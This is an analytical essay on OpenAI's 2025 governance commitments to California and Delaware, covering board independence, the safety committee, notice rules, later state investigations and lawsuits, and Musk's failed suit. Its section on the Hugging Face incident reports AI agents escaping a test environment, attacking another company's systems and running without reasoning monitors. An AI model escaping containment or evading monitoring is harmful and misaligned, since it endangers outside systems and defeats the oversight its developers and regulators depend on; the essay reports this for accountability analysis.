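Clause 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The first condition is easy to check, but the clause lets OpenAI Group's own board decide whether a director meets the second.

The two conditions can give very different counts of independent directors. In September 2026 nine people sat on both boards and only Altman worked for OpenAI, so the other eight could count as independent if the board saw no problem with their outside interests. Not For Private Gain, however, lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the nine, including Altman. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI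 customer. If all such ties disqualified a director, only three would be independent.

It is odd to let a board certify its own members, though a customer relationship need not corrupt anyone's judgment, and people who know the industry often have some connection to its largest companies. To prove a breach, the state would probably have to show that the board never made the determination or made it in bad faith. It might not be enough to show that a sensible outsider would have decided differently.

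Clause 14 requires that, within a year of the recapitalization, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this means someone already on both boards must leave OpenAI Group's. The Delaware Department of Justice says its version requires the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the chair, who don't serve on OpenAI Group's board, so a newly appointed director could count as the second. Neither version requires the second director to know anything about AI safety.

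### Do overlapping boards make control meaningless?

Critics' objection to the overlapping boards applies to the Foundation's approval rights and its claim to the company's resources, as well as its power to remove directors. All three depend on a board that would be acting largely against itself. Not For Private Gain adds that if most directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock would chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Foundation's control would then work much like the special shares that founders use to keep their jobs.

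The strongest reply is that, under the mission-only rule, a director considering a safety issue owes a duty to the mission on both boards, so in law there are no competing loyalties. The overlap also gives the states some influence over OpenAI Group's directors, because nearly all of them have duties to the charity and an attorney general can sue them for breaching those duties. The states would have no such claim if the boards were completely separate. Directors who sit on both boards also know more about the business than outsiders would.

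The memorandum also requires shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board. This seems a weak safeguard, partly because OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. Training can remind directors of those duties, but it won't make them want to overrule a decision they just made on the other board. The separate chair is more valuable because Kolter, though he has only one vote, can tell the Foundation's board or the attorneys general what happened in the company's meetings.

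Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, have almost the opposite worry. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions of dollars from investors and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up. Their title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board clashed with its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that OpenAI's board is hardly more constrained than it was in 2023, when it dismissed Altman. He doesn't expect anything "crazy" from the current board, which he says Altman selected, but he thinks people should judge the structure over decades and imagine less friendly successors.

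Both views can be right, because the Foundation's legal powers are strong enough to worry investors, but the overlap between the two boards makes the current directors unlikely to use those powers against the company. The overlap does the most harm on matters other than safety, because a director's duties on those matters differ between the boards. For example, if OpenAI Group wanted to buy out the Foundation's control, nearly the same people would negotiate for the buyer and the seller. The attorneys general required only two directors without that conflict, which looks like the weakest of the governance terms they obtained.

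### Resources, reports and the headquarters

A supervisor needs staff and information. Under clause 13, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, for free, the employees, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. These terms are generous to the Foundation, which could, for example, have OpenAI's own engineers test a model for the committee.

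But OpenAI Group can't refuse a request the Foundation hasn't made. If the Foundation never made one, the state would have to argue that the Foundation's directors were neglecting their duties. If OpenAI Group did refuse a request, the Foundation would be the natural plaintiff, and most of its directors would be suing a company they also run.

Clause 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Delaware law doesn't require public benefit corporations to publish such reports. The state could easily prove that a report was missing, but it would have more trouble challenging a polished report with little substance, because the clause doesn't specify any contents or require an outside auditor.

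The states may learn more from private meetings. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress". An attorney general could learn a great deal by asking for these meetings, but might learn very little otherwise, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

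Some of the other promises are worded too loosely to enforce easily. OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and almost any safety feature would count as a measure. The promise to keep both headquarters in California depends on the Foundation's ability to advance the mission and on both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided in good faith that leaving California would serve the mission, they could probably do so after giving 21 days' notice.

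### What happens in the 21 days?

If a larger technology company wanted to buy control of OpenAI Group, OpenAI Group couldn't sign the deal without the Foundation's written approval. Even if the Foundation's directors were ready to agree, the Foundation would have to notify California at least 21 days before giving that approval.

The Foundation's lawyers deliver the notice at 5.30 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. Because it arrives after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on the next business day, Monday 8 March, so the Foundation can consent on Monday 29 March at the earliest.

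The notice must also contain all the material facts, and under clause 20 an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. Suppose the notice omits a side agreement about the buyer's access to unreleased models, and the Foundation supplies that agreement at noon on Monday 22 March. The 21 days start then, and the earliest date for consent moves to 12 April. The memorandum doesn't establish who decides whether a notice is complete. If the Foundation insisted that its first notice was complete, the state would have to ask a judge.

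During this period, the attorney general's office can demand more information and hire experts to study the deal. The Foundation must pay the office's reasonable direct costs, so a small budget shouldn't prevent a thorough review. No clause gives the attorney general the power to approve or reject the deal, although the costs the Foundation must cover include those of "making the determination", which sounds like such a decision. On 12 April the Foundation may consent even if the attorney general has objected in writing.

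To stop the deal, the attorney general would have to sue. If the Foundation had broken the notice rules, the state could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum. Otherwise, the state would need another claim, most likely that the directors were breaching their duties or misusing charitable property. Either way, the state would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would block the deal during the case. It would have to persuade the judge that it had a good chance of winning and that waiting for a final ruling would cause serious harm.

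Twenty-one days is not long for this. In the Hershey case, Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a preliminary injunction 23 days after going to court, not counting the time spent preparing the case. But the Foundation's consent would not complete the sale. A purchase of this size would normally need an antitrust review that takes months, and the attorney general could sue during that time. The threat of a lawsuit could also lead the buyer and the Foundation to offer concessions, as OpenAI did in 2025.

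Clause 19 gives California only one day more notice than state law already requires for large asset sales by charities. It is useful mainly because it covers changes at OpenAI Group that may not involve a sale by the charity, such as a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Delaware gets similar notice and could bring its own case in the Court of Chancery.

### Could the Foundation give up control without notice?

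The Foundation's approval rights last only while it holds the Class N stock. Under clause 2, its board decides whether to give up that stock. Giving it up would be the most important decision the Foundation could make about OpenAI, but clause 19 does not list it among the steps that require notice.

The state's best argument would be that giving up the stock is a "change of control of the PBC". In ordinary English it is, because the Foundation would lose the right to choose the board. But the memorandum doesn't define the phrase, and in business contracts it often means that a particular buyer acquires control. If the Foundation surrendered its stock and left thousands of stockholders to elect the directors, OpenAI could argue that nobody had acquired control. It could also argue that the Foundation was making its own decision, whereas clause 19 applies when the Foundation is "consenting"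 to something.

The state could also rely on the part of clause 19 that covers charter amendments weakening the Class N rights. That would work if OpenAI had to amend the charter to carry out the surrender, but it might not if the Foundation handed back or transferred the shares without amending it.

I think a judge would probably side with the state, because a notice clause meant to protect the Foundation's control would be little use if the Foundation could end that control in secret.

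The loophole matters more for later decisions. If the Foundation no longer held the stock, OpenAI Group could change its mission or sell itself without the Foundation's approval, so the Foundation's duty to notify the state before "consenting" would rarely apply.

Even without notice, the Foundation's directors would have to show that giving up control served the mission, and either attorney general could sue them if it didn't. But a lawsuit is much easier to win before the Foundation gives up the stock. California and OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding any surrender or transfer of Class N stock to the list in clause 19.

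## Has OpenAI kept the terms, and what have the states done since?

OpenAI seems to have kept most of the promises that outsiders can check. In September 2026, eleven months after the deal, Not For Private Gain (2026) graded the company on twenty commitments to the two states. It counted five as kept, including the California headquarters and the Foundation's Class N stock. It presumed eight more kept, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise.

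The campaign said OpenAI may have broken three commitments: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It thought OpenAI had only partly kept its promise to protect teenagers and others, and it couldn't tell whether the required committees of independent directors existed. The other two commitments, a second Foundation-only director and the first annual report, were not yet due.

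Although Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and had no reason to grade generously, it declared no definite breach. But the eight presumptions show how little the public can see. The meetings with the attorneys general, the directors' training and the safety committee's contract with OpenAI Group are all private.

### What has the safety committee done?

The best evidence about the Safety and Security Committee comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which delayed them too. He said there had been no pushback.

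So the committee's power is more than a formality, but its extent is unclear because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's description could fit either a two-day wait for a test result or a three-month wait over a dangerous capability. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the states' deal. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it hasn't yet asked for anything expensive.

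The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". This fairly describes who does the technical work, but it leaves out the oversight role that the states had negotiated for the Foundation. Clause 13 allows the Foundation to ask for OpenAI Group's engineers to help with that oversight, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

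### What was the committee's part in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI's staff had already made several decisions that look like "safety and security issues" under clause 8. On 27 June, employees who had linked suspicious activity to the tests advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI resumed testing. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation.

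If the committee knew and let the tests continue, a state could reasonably ask whether its members had done their duty. It seems more likely that nobody told them, since OpenAI's own staff had not understood the significance of the early signs. In that case, Kolter's right to information would not have helped, because it covers only what reaches OpenAI Group's board. The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, was also of little use because OpenAI had not released the models.

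Not For Private Gain lists the mission-only rule as potentially broken, partly because of the attack, but the public evidence doesn't support that. The rule, clause 8, limits what OpenAI Group's directors may consider, so carelessness by employees alone wouldn't break it. Nobody has shown that the directors made any decision about these tests, let alone that they put profit first.

OpenAI's written safety policy was also out of date. The Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, so it didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, an unreleased model, and promised to update the framework.

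None of the twenty commitments requires OpenAI to follow this policy or to keep any particular safety team. OpenAI dissolved four such teams over roughly two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026. The committee could probably insist on both under its power to require measures against risk, but it would have to choose to.

### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

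By 28 October 2026, the Foundation needed to have a second director who did not also serve on OpenAI Group's board. In July it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, so neither met that requirement. On 9 September, it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board alone. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI systems act in line with human interests, and led similar research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

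Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the term, but not the literal wording of California's, because no shared director left OpenAI Group's board. A judge would probably still accept it, since California wanted a second director without a duty to the company and got one. Even *OpenAI Report Card* treats the clause as met, though it calls the appointment the "bare minimum". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

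OpenAI did more than the terms required in one respect, because board member Christiano specializes in AI safety and openly worries about the risks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

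Critics suspect that OpenAI chose Christiano to improve its image after the Hugging Face attack. Even if it did, he would be no less useful on the committee, which he also joined. But if the committee still has its earlier four members, the three who also owe duties to OpenAI Group can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

### Directors' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, which makes AI chips. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally own shares in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In total, he has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

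*OpenAI Report Card* describes these dealings as "a pattern of self-dealing". Ownership stakes alone don't prove this, because a company can lawfully trade with a business that its directors partly own, usually if directors with no financial interest in the deal approve it with full information, or if the terms are fair. So the important facts are who negotiated the Cerebras contract, who voted for it and whether OpenAI paid a fair price.

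Clause 16 of the 2025 terms requires conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors, including one for audit and risk. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the details of its policy or confirmed who sits on these committees. The newest directors also have ties to OpenAI, because Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

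If the attorneys general ever sue OpenAI's directors personally, these contracts may give them a stronger case than safety decisions would. In past cases against charities, states have won most often when leaders enriched themselves, and a court can value a chip contract far more easily than it can judge a decision to test a model.

### The annual report and the word "safely"

By early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the recapitalization, OpenAI seems not to have published the first mission report that clause 17 requires. The natural meaning of "at least annually" is that the report was due by the end of October. But the clause doesn't set a date, and OpenAI could argue that an annual report comes after the year it covers.

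The delay looks worse given that Anthropic, which has no agreement of this kind with an attorney general, has published a public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026). The report measures the company's progress against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is still the company's account of itself, but it gives outsiders a definition of success they can dispute.

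Critics also accuse OpenAI of deleting safety from its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings year by year. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and no longer mentioned safety.

This doesn't break clause 3, because a tax form can't amend the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain also counts the clause as kept. Ebrahim, a scholar at Tufts University's Fletcher School, made a more practical objection in Fortune (2026): if neither organisation's mission mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". But the states didn't rely on the mission alone. The memorandum names safety in several other clauses, which weakens his objection.

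### The states investigate

Most states have no role in supervising OpenAI's charity, but any attorney general can enforce their state's consumer protection laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. By the middle of that month, 42 attorneys general were jointly investigating how OpenAI handles users' safety and personal data and how it treats children, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. They asked the company for documents about its activities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*.

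These inquiries concern what OpenAI does to its users. After the Hugging Face attack, California and Delaware, which had negotiated the 2025 terms, began to investigate how OpenAI develops its models. California announced a formal investigation in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Delaware has also served a subpoena, Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

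The memorandum already entitled California to regular meetings and "timely information". Bonta may have used a subpoena because he wanted documents he could show to a judge, but he would have needed the subpoena less if the meetings had been working well.

### California sues

On 16 November 2026, 47 days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants.

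The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint also alleges that the attack was one of many such events, and that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

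Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the company's response is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's promise of timely information.

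To show that the danger is serious, the state quotes a warning about catastrophic loss of control, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board, so the state seems to be using a Foundation director's words as evidence in a case against the Foundation.

The state wants civil penalties, an injunction and "abatement", meaning an order to remove a continuing danger to the public. An injunction could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor its tests properly or bring in outside reviewers. Violating the injunction, unlike breaching the memorandum, could be contempt of court.

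The case has barely begun, and OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December because defendants in California normally have 30 days after service to respond. OpenAI had already called the attack a possible "warning shot" and acknowledged that its monitors for the models' reasoning had not run on the tests involved, so the main dispute may be about what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether its public assurances were misleading.

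On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessments could address some of the state's concerns, but they are voluntary, and Bonta is asking for measures that a court can enforce.

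### Why didn't California sue over the 2025 terms?

The caption of the complaint cites only California's unfair competition law and a statute on public nuisances. It cites no charity law, and the opening allegations don't mention the memorandum, the mission-only rule or the safety committee. The state had several other possible claims:

| Legal basis | What the state would have to prove | What it could get |
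| --- | --- | --- |
| California memorandum | The Foundation broke a particular promise | An order to keep the promise, with no set penalty |
| Directors' duties to the charity | Directors were disloyal, careless or acting in bad faith | Orders against the directors, repayment or their removal |
| Unfair competition law | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading | An injunction and penalties for each violation |
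| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangers a right that the public shares | An order to remove the danger |
| SB 53, California's AI safety law | OpenAI broke the law's rules or its own published safety framework | Up to $1 million for each violation |

The memorandum would have been a poor basis for this case because the Foundation signed it, but OpenAI Group ran the tests. The mission-only rule also applies to directors, and the known decisions came from employees. To prove a breach, the state would need evidence of what directors knew and considered, and the state says OpenAI has withheld most of what it requested.

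A claim about directors' duties would have the same problem, and judges usually defer to directors who make honest, properly informed decisions. Under the unfair competition law, the state can start with public evidence. It can compare what OpenAI told customers about its test environments with what happened in them, and it doesn't have to prove that any director had a bad motive.

SB 53 looks like a more natural fit. A company can be liable under that law for breaking the framework it publishes. But OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain says it mostly covers models released to outside users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, so the framework may not cover them.

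SB 53 may still matter for released models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the watchdog group the Midas Project says OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including assessments of "loss of control". OpenAI rejected a similar accusation from a watchdog in February about an earlier model.

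A win against OpenAI under general laws would also set a more useful precedent. Bonta could then threaten the rest of the industry with the same claims, whereas a win under the memorandum would bind only OpenAI. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems, and no charity controls either company.

The claims Bonta chose have weaknesses too. Nuisance law mainly covers conditions that threaten a whole community, and OpenAI can argue that it harmed only a few organisations and has since fixed the problem. That is probably why the state emphasises the 80 losses of control and describes a continuing threat to anything connected to the internet. On the unfair competition claim, OpenAI can point out that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, as the state acknowledges.

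Bonta also has an awkward conflict, because he is supposed to protect the Foundation's assets and is now seeking penalties from the Foundation and from the company that makes up most of its wealth. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's share of OpenAI Group may have fallen to about 22% after a fundraising round in March 2026. At that share, the Foundation would indirectly bear about $220 million of a $1 billion fine on the company. An injunction would cost the Foundation much less and do more for its mission.

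### Did the 2025 deal fail its first serious test?

The case for the deal is that OpenAI still answers to two states in a way that no other leading AI company does. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have made the Foundation a grantmaker with no control over the business. Instead, the Foundation's committee has formally asked for two delays, and an outspoken safety researcher has joined it. California and Delaware kept all their ordinary powers when they agreed not to object to the deal, and within about four months of the attack one had sued and the other had served a subpoena. Because the Foundation is a defendant in California, a court order could also bind the organisation that appoints OpenAI Group's directors.

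In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced that the concessions he had obtained from OpenAI would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later he wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If his later statement is right, the concessions did not do what he said they would. His lawsuit relied on laws that he could have used even if OpenAI had never been a charity.

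The critics have the better argument about the Hugging Face attack. There is no public sign that the mission-only rule or the committee affected any decision before it, and the states apparently got no warning through their right to regular information. But the attack is weak evidence about the rest of the deal. Most of the terms cover decisions that reach the board, such as releasing a model or selling the company, so they were never likely to stop engineers from misjudging a test.

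The states may get a chance to improve the terms. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, and a company selling shares has a strong reason to settle a lawsuit by its home state. A settlement in the form of a court judgment could define "safety and security issues", give the committee its own staff and require managers to tell Kolter when a test goes wrong. Bonta has more leverage to ask for these changes now than he will after the shares are on sale.

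## Why did Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fail?

Elon Musk sued OpenAI too late. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had missed the legal deadline for claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he helped to found. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims the same day. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had violated its mission.

Musk still got further than donors usually do. The judge let him sue over gifts he had made years earlier, and his lawyers obtained OpenAI's internal messages and questioned its leaders under oath.

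### Two lawsuits

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in San Francisco's superior court on 29 February 2024. He accused them of breaking an agreement to run OpenAI as a nonprofit that would share its technology with the public. He withdrew the suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and gave no public reason.

Musk sued again, this time in federal court, on 5 August 2024. That November he added two plaintiffs, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had also worked for him. He also added several defendants, including Microsoft. The complaint now had 26 claims, from breach of charitable trust to antitrust violations. It named Bonta as a defendant because he had not yet answered a request to join the case as a plaintiff.

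### Why did the judge refuse an injunction?

Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company while the case continued. She had to weigh his chance of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Musk a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025. Musk and OpenAI had never signed a contract or gift agreement, so he relied mostly on emails. In one from June 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose technology would be used "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) called the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. She concluded that whether he could prove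 a charitable trust was a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

The judge leaned towards Musk on almost everything else about the trust claim. She wrote that if a trust existed, the public would benefit from an order protecting it, and using tax-subsidised donations to fund a conversion would cause irreparable harm. She offered to hold a trial on this claim in autumn 2025, but it did not begin until April 2026. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the ruling to mean that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan but that the court needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

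Musk also weakened his own case when his group bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets the week after the hearing. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm. It was also hard to reconcile with his argument that the charity must not part with its assets.

His other requests were less successful. xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund competitors, but its main evidence was three newspaper articles, and Altman denied the allegation in a sworn statement. Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing. The judge dismissed that claim because the California statute lets members of a charity sue only while they are members, and both had left.

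Zilis was on OpenAI's board until March 2023, so she was still a director when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI that January. Musk later said this deal had revealed the breach. If Zilis had sued as a director then, *Turner v. Victoria* would have let her continue the suit after leaving the board, but she did not join Musk's lawsuit until November 2024.

### What did the attorneys general and other groups do?

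Musk could have sued as a relator with Bonta's permission, and nobody could then have objected that he was only a donor. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, saying it did not see how the lawsuit served the public interest. Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets made that position easy to defend. Bonta was also investigating OpenAI himself, and sharing a case with one of OpenAI's competitors would have complicated his negotiations with the company.

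Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed a brief in December 2024 to tell the judge that she was already reviewing whether the restructuring served the charity's purposes or private interests.

Others supported Musk's position without joining his case. Encode, a youth-led AI policy campaign group, filed a brief in favour of the injunction in December 2024. The group argued that the public had a strong interest in keeping AGI under the control of a charity that must put safety and public benefit first. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a brief that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit staff. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain in place.

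Groups that file friend-of-the-court briefs can influence a judge, but they cannot call witnesses, settle the case or appeal. Unlike Musk, Encode and the former employees had no competing AI company, so their reasons to want OpenAI to fail were much less obvious. But neither had a clear right to sue.

### How did a donor get standing?

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. Most of it came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million covered office rent until September 2020. In an October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that these gifts gave him no right to sue, that they had not created a trust, and that he had sued too late. Summary judgment ends a case before trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

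Gonzalez Rogers rejected all three arguments on 15 January 2026. She explained why donors like Musk can sue in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* bars the settlor, the person who set up the trust, from suing, but the third edition lets settlors sue. California's courts adopted the second edition in *Holt* but have since used the third as an update, and she saw no reason to treat the rule on settlors differently.

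She also found that Musk had a special interest, because he had kept a right to advise on where his money went and had some evidence that he attached conditions to it. This part of the ruling is less convincing. She compared Musk to the donor in *L.B. Research*, the UCLA case, but that donor had a written agreement naming a replacement recipient. Musk had a right to advise on which charity would receive his money, and it's hard to see how that gave him a say in what OpenAI did with it afterwards.

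OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not given it the money directly. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI got its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, then advises the fund on which charities to support. OpenAI cited a 2022 appeal decision that a donor could not sue over the fees his fund charged. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that received the gifts for breaking their alleged terms. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

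OpenAI argued that the California statute on who may sue over a charitable trust did not apply to a Delaware corporation. In a footnote, the judge held that it did, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and mainly worked there. The nonprofits that petitioned Bonta in 2025 had made a similar argument. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so another could disagree, but an AI lab based in California can no longer be confident that incorporating in Delaware exempts it from the statute.

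### Did his gifts create a trust?

A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a sign that the donor meant to create a trust. Under the rules the judge applied, a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk had only supported its general mission. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that its technology be open source.

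Gonzalez Rogers thought these conditions could create a trust even though they overlapped with what OpenAI was already promising to do. Similarly, money given to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, although the hospital already does research. Whether Musk had actually set the conditions was a question for trial. Legal experts had told Fortune (2025) that this was debatable.

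Musk's best evidence on this point came from 2015, when Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went "in the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. But in its founding certificate, OpenAI promised to open-source technology only "when applicable", which makes an unconditional promise of open source harder to believe. The promise to remain a nonprofit had better support, because the certificate says that OpenAI is not organised for anyone's private gain. However, the nonprofit still exists, so Musk would also have had to show that moving its work into a for-profit company broke that promise.

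### Which claims reached the jury?

The judge had split the case into two phases and postponed the antitrust claims. Three claims were left in the first phase when the jury began deliberating. The deadlines below combine the time limits with the dates in The American Bazaar (2026). A claim was too late if Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong before the date in the last column.

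| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Cut-off date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

The first two dates are counted back from the day Musk filed the federal case. Microsoft's date is later because Musk did not add the company as a defendant until 14 November 2024.

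To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants had received a benefit at his expense and that it was unjust for them to keep it. For the claim against Microsoft, he had to prove that OpenAI's side had committed a breach and that Microsoft knew of it and substantially helped. His evidence included a striking March 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. The officer could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

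### What did Musk want from the court?

Musk changed the remedies he sought a few weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he had sought only a payment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit to himself, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). He amended his request in April. By the trial he wanted up to $150 billion for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the unwinding of the for-profit company, Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

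The complaint about timing was fair, but the new list of demands fit Musk's theory much better. If his gifts had created a trust, any money recovered had to be used for the trust's charitable purpose. The original demand would instead have given Musk most of the wealth of the nonprofit he said he was protecting.

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave. Such an estimate depends on how much of OpenAI's later success one credits to its early donors rather than to the researchers who built the models or the investors who paid for most of the computing power.

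Unwinding the recapitalization would have been harder still, because Bonta and Jennings had agreed in October 2025 not to oppose it and new investors had since bought shares. Gonzalez Rogers never reached the question of whether one donor could undo a deal that two public enforcers had accepted.

### The trial in Oakland

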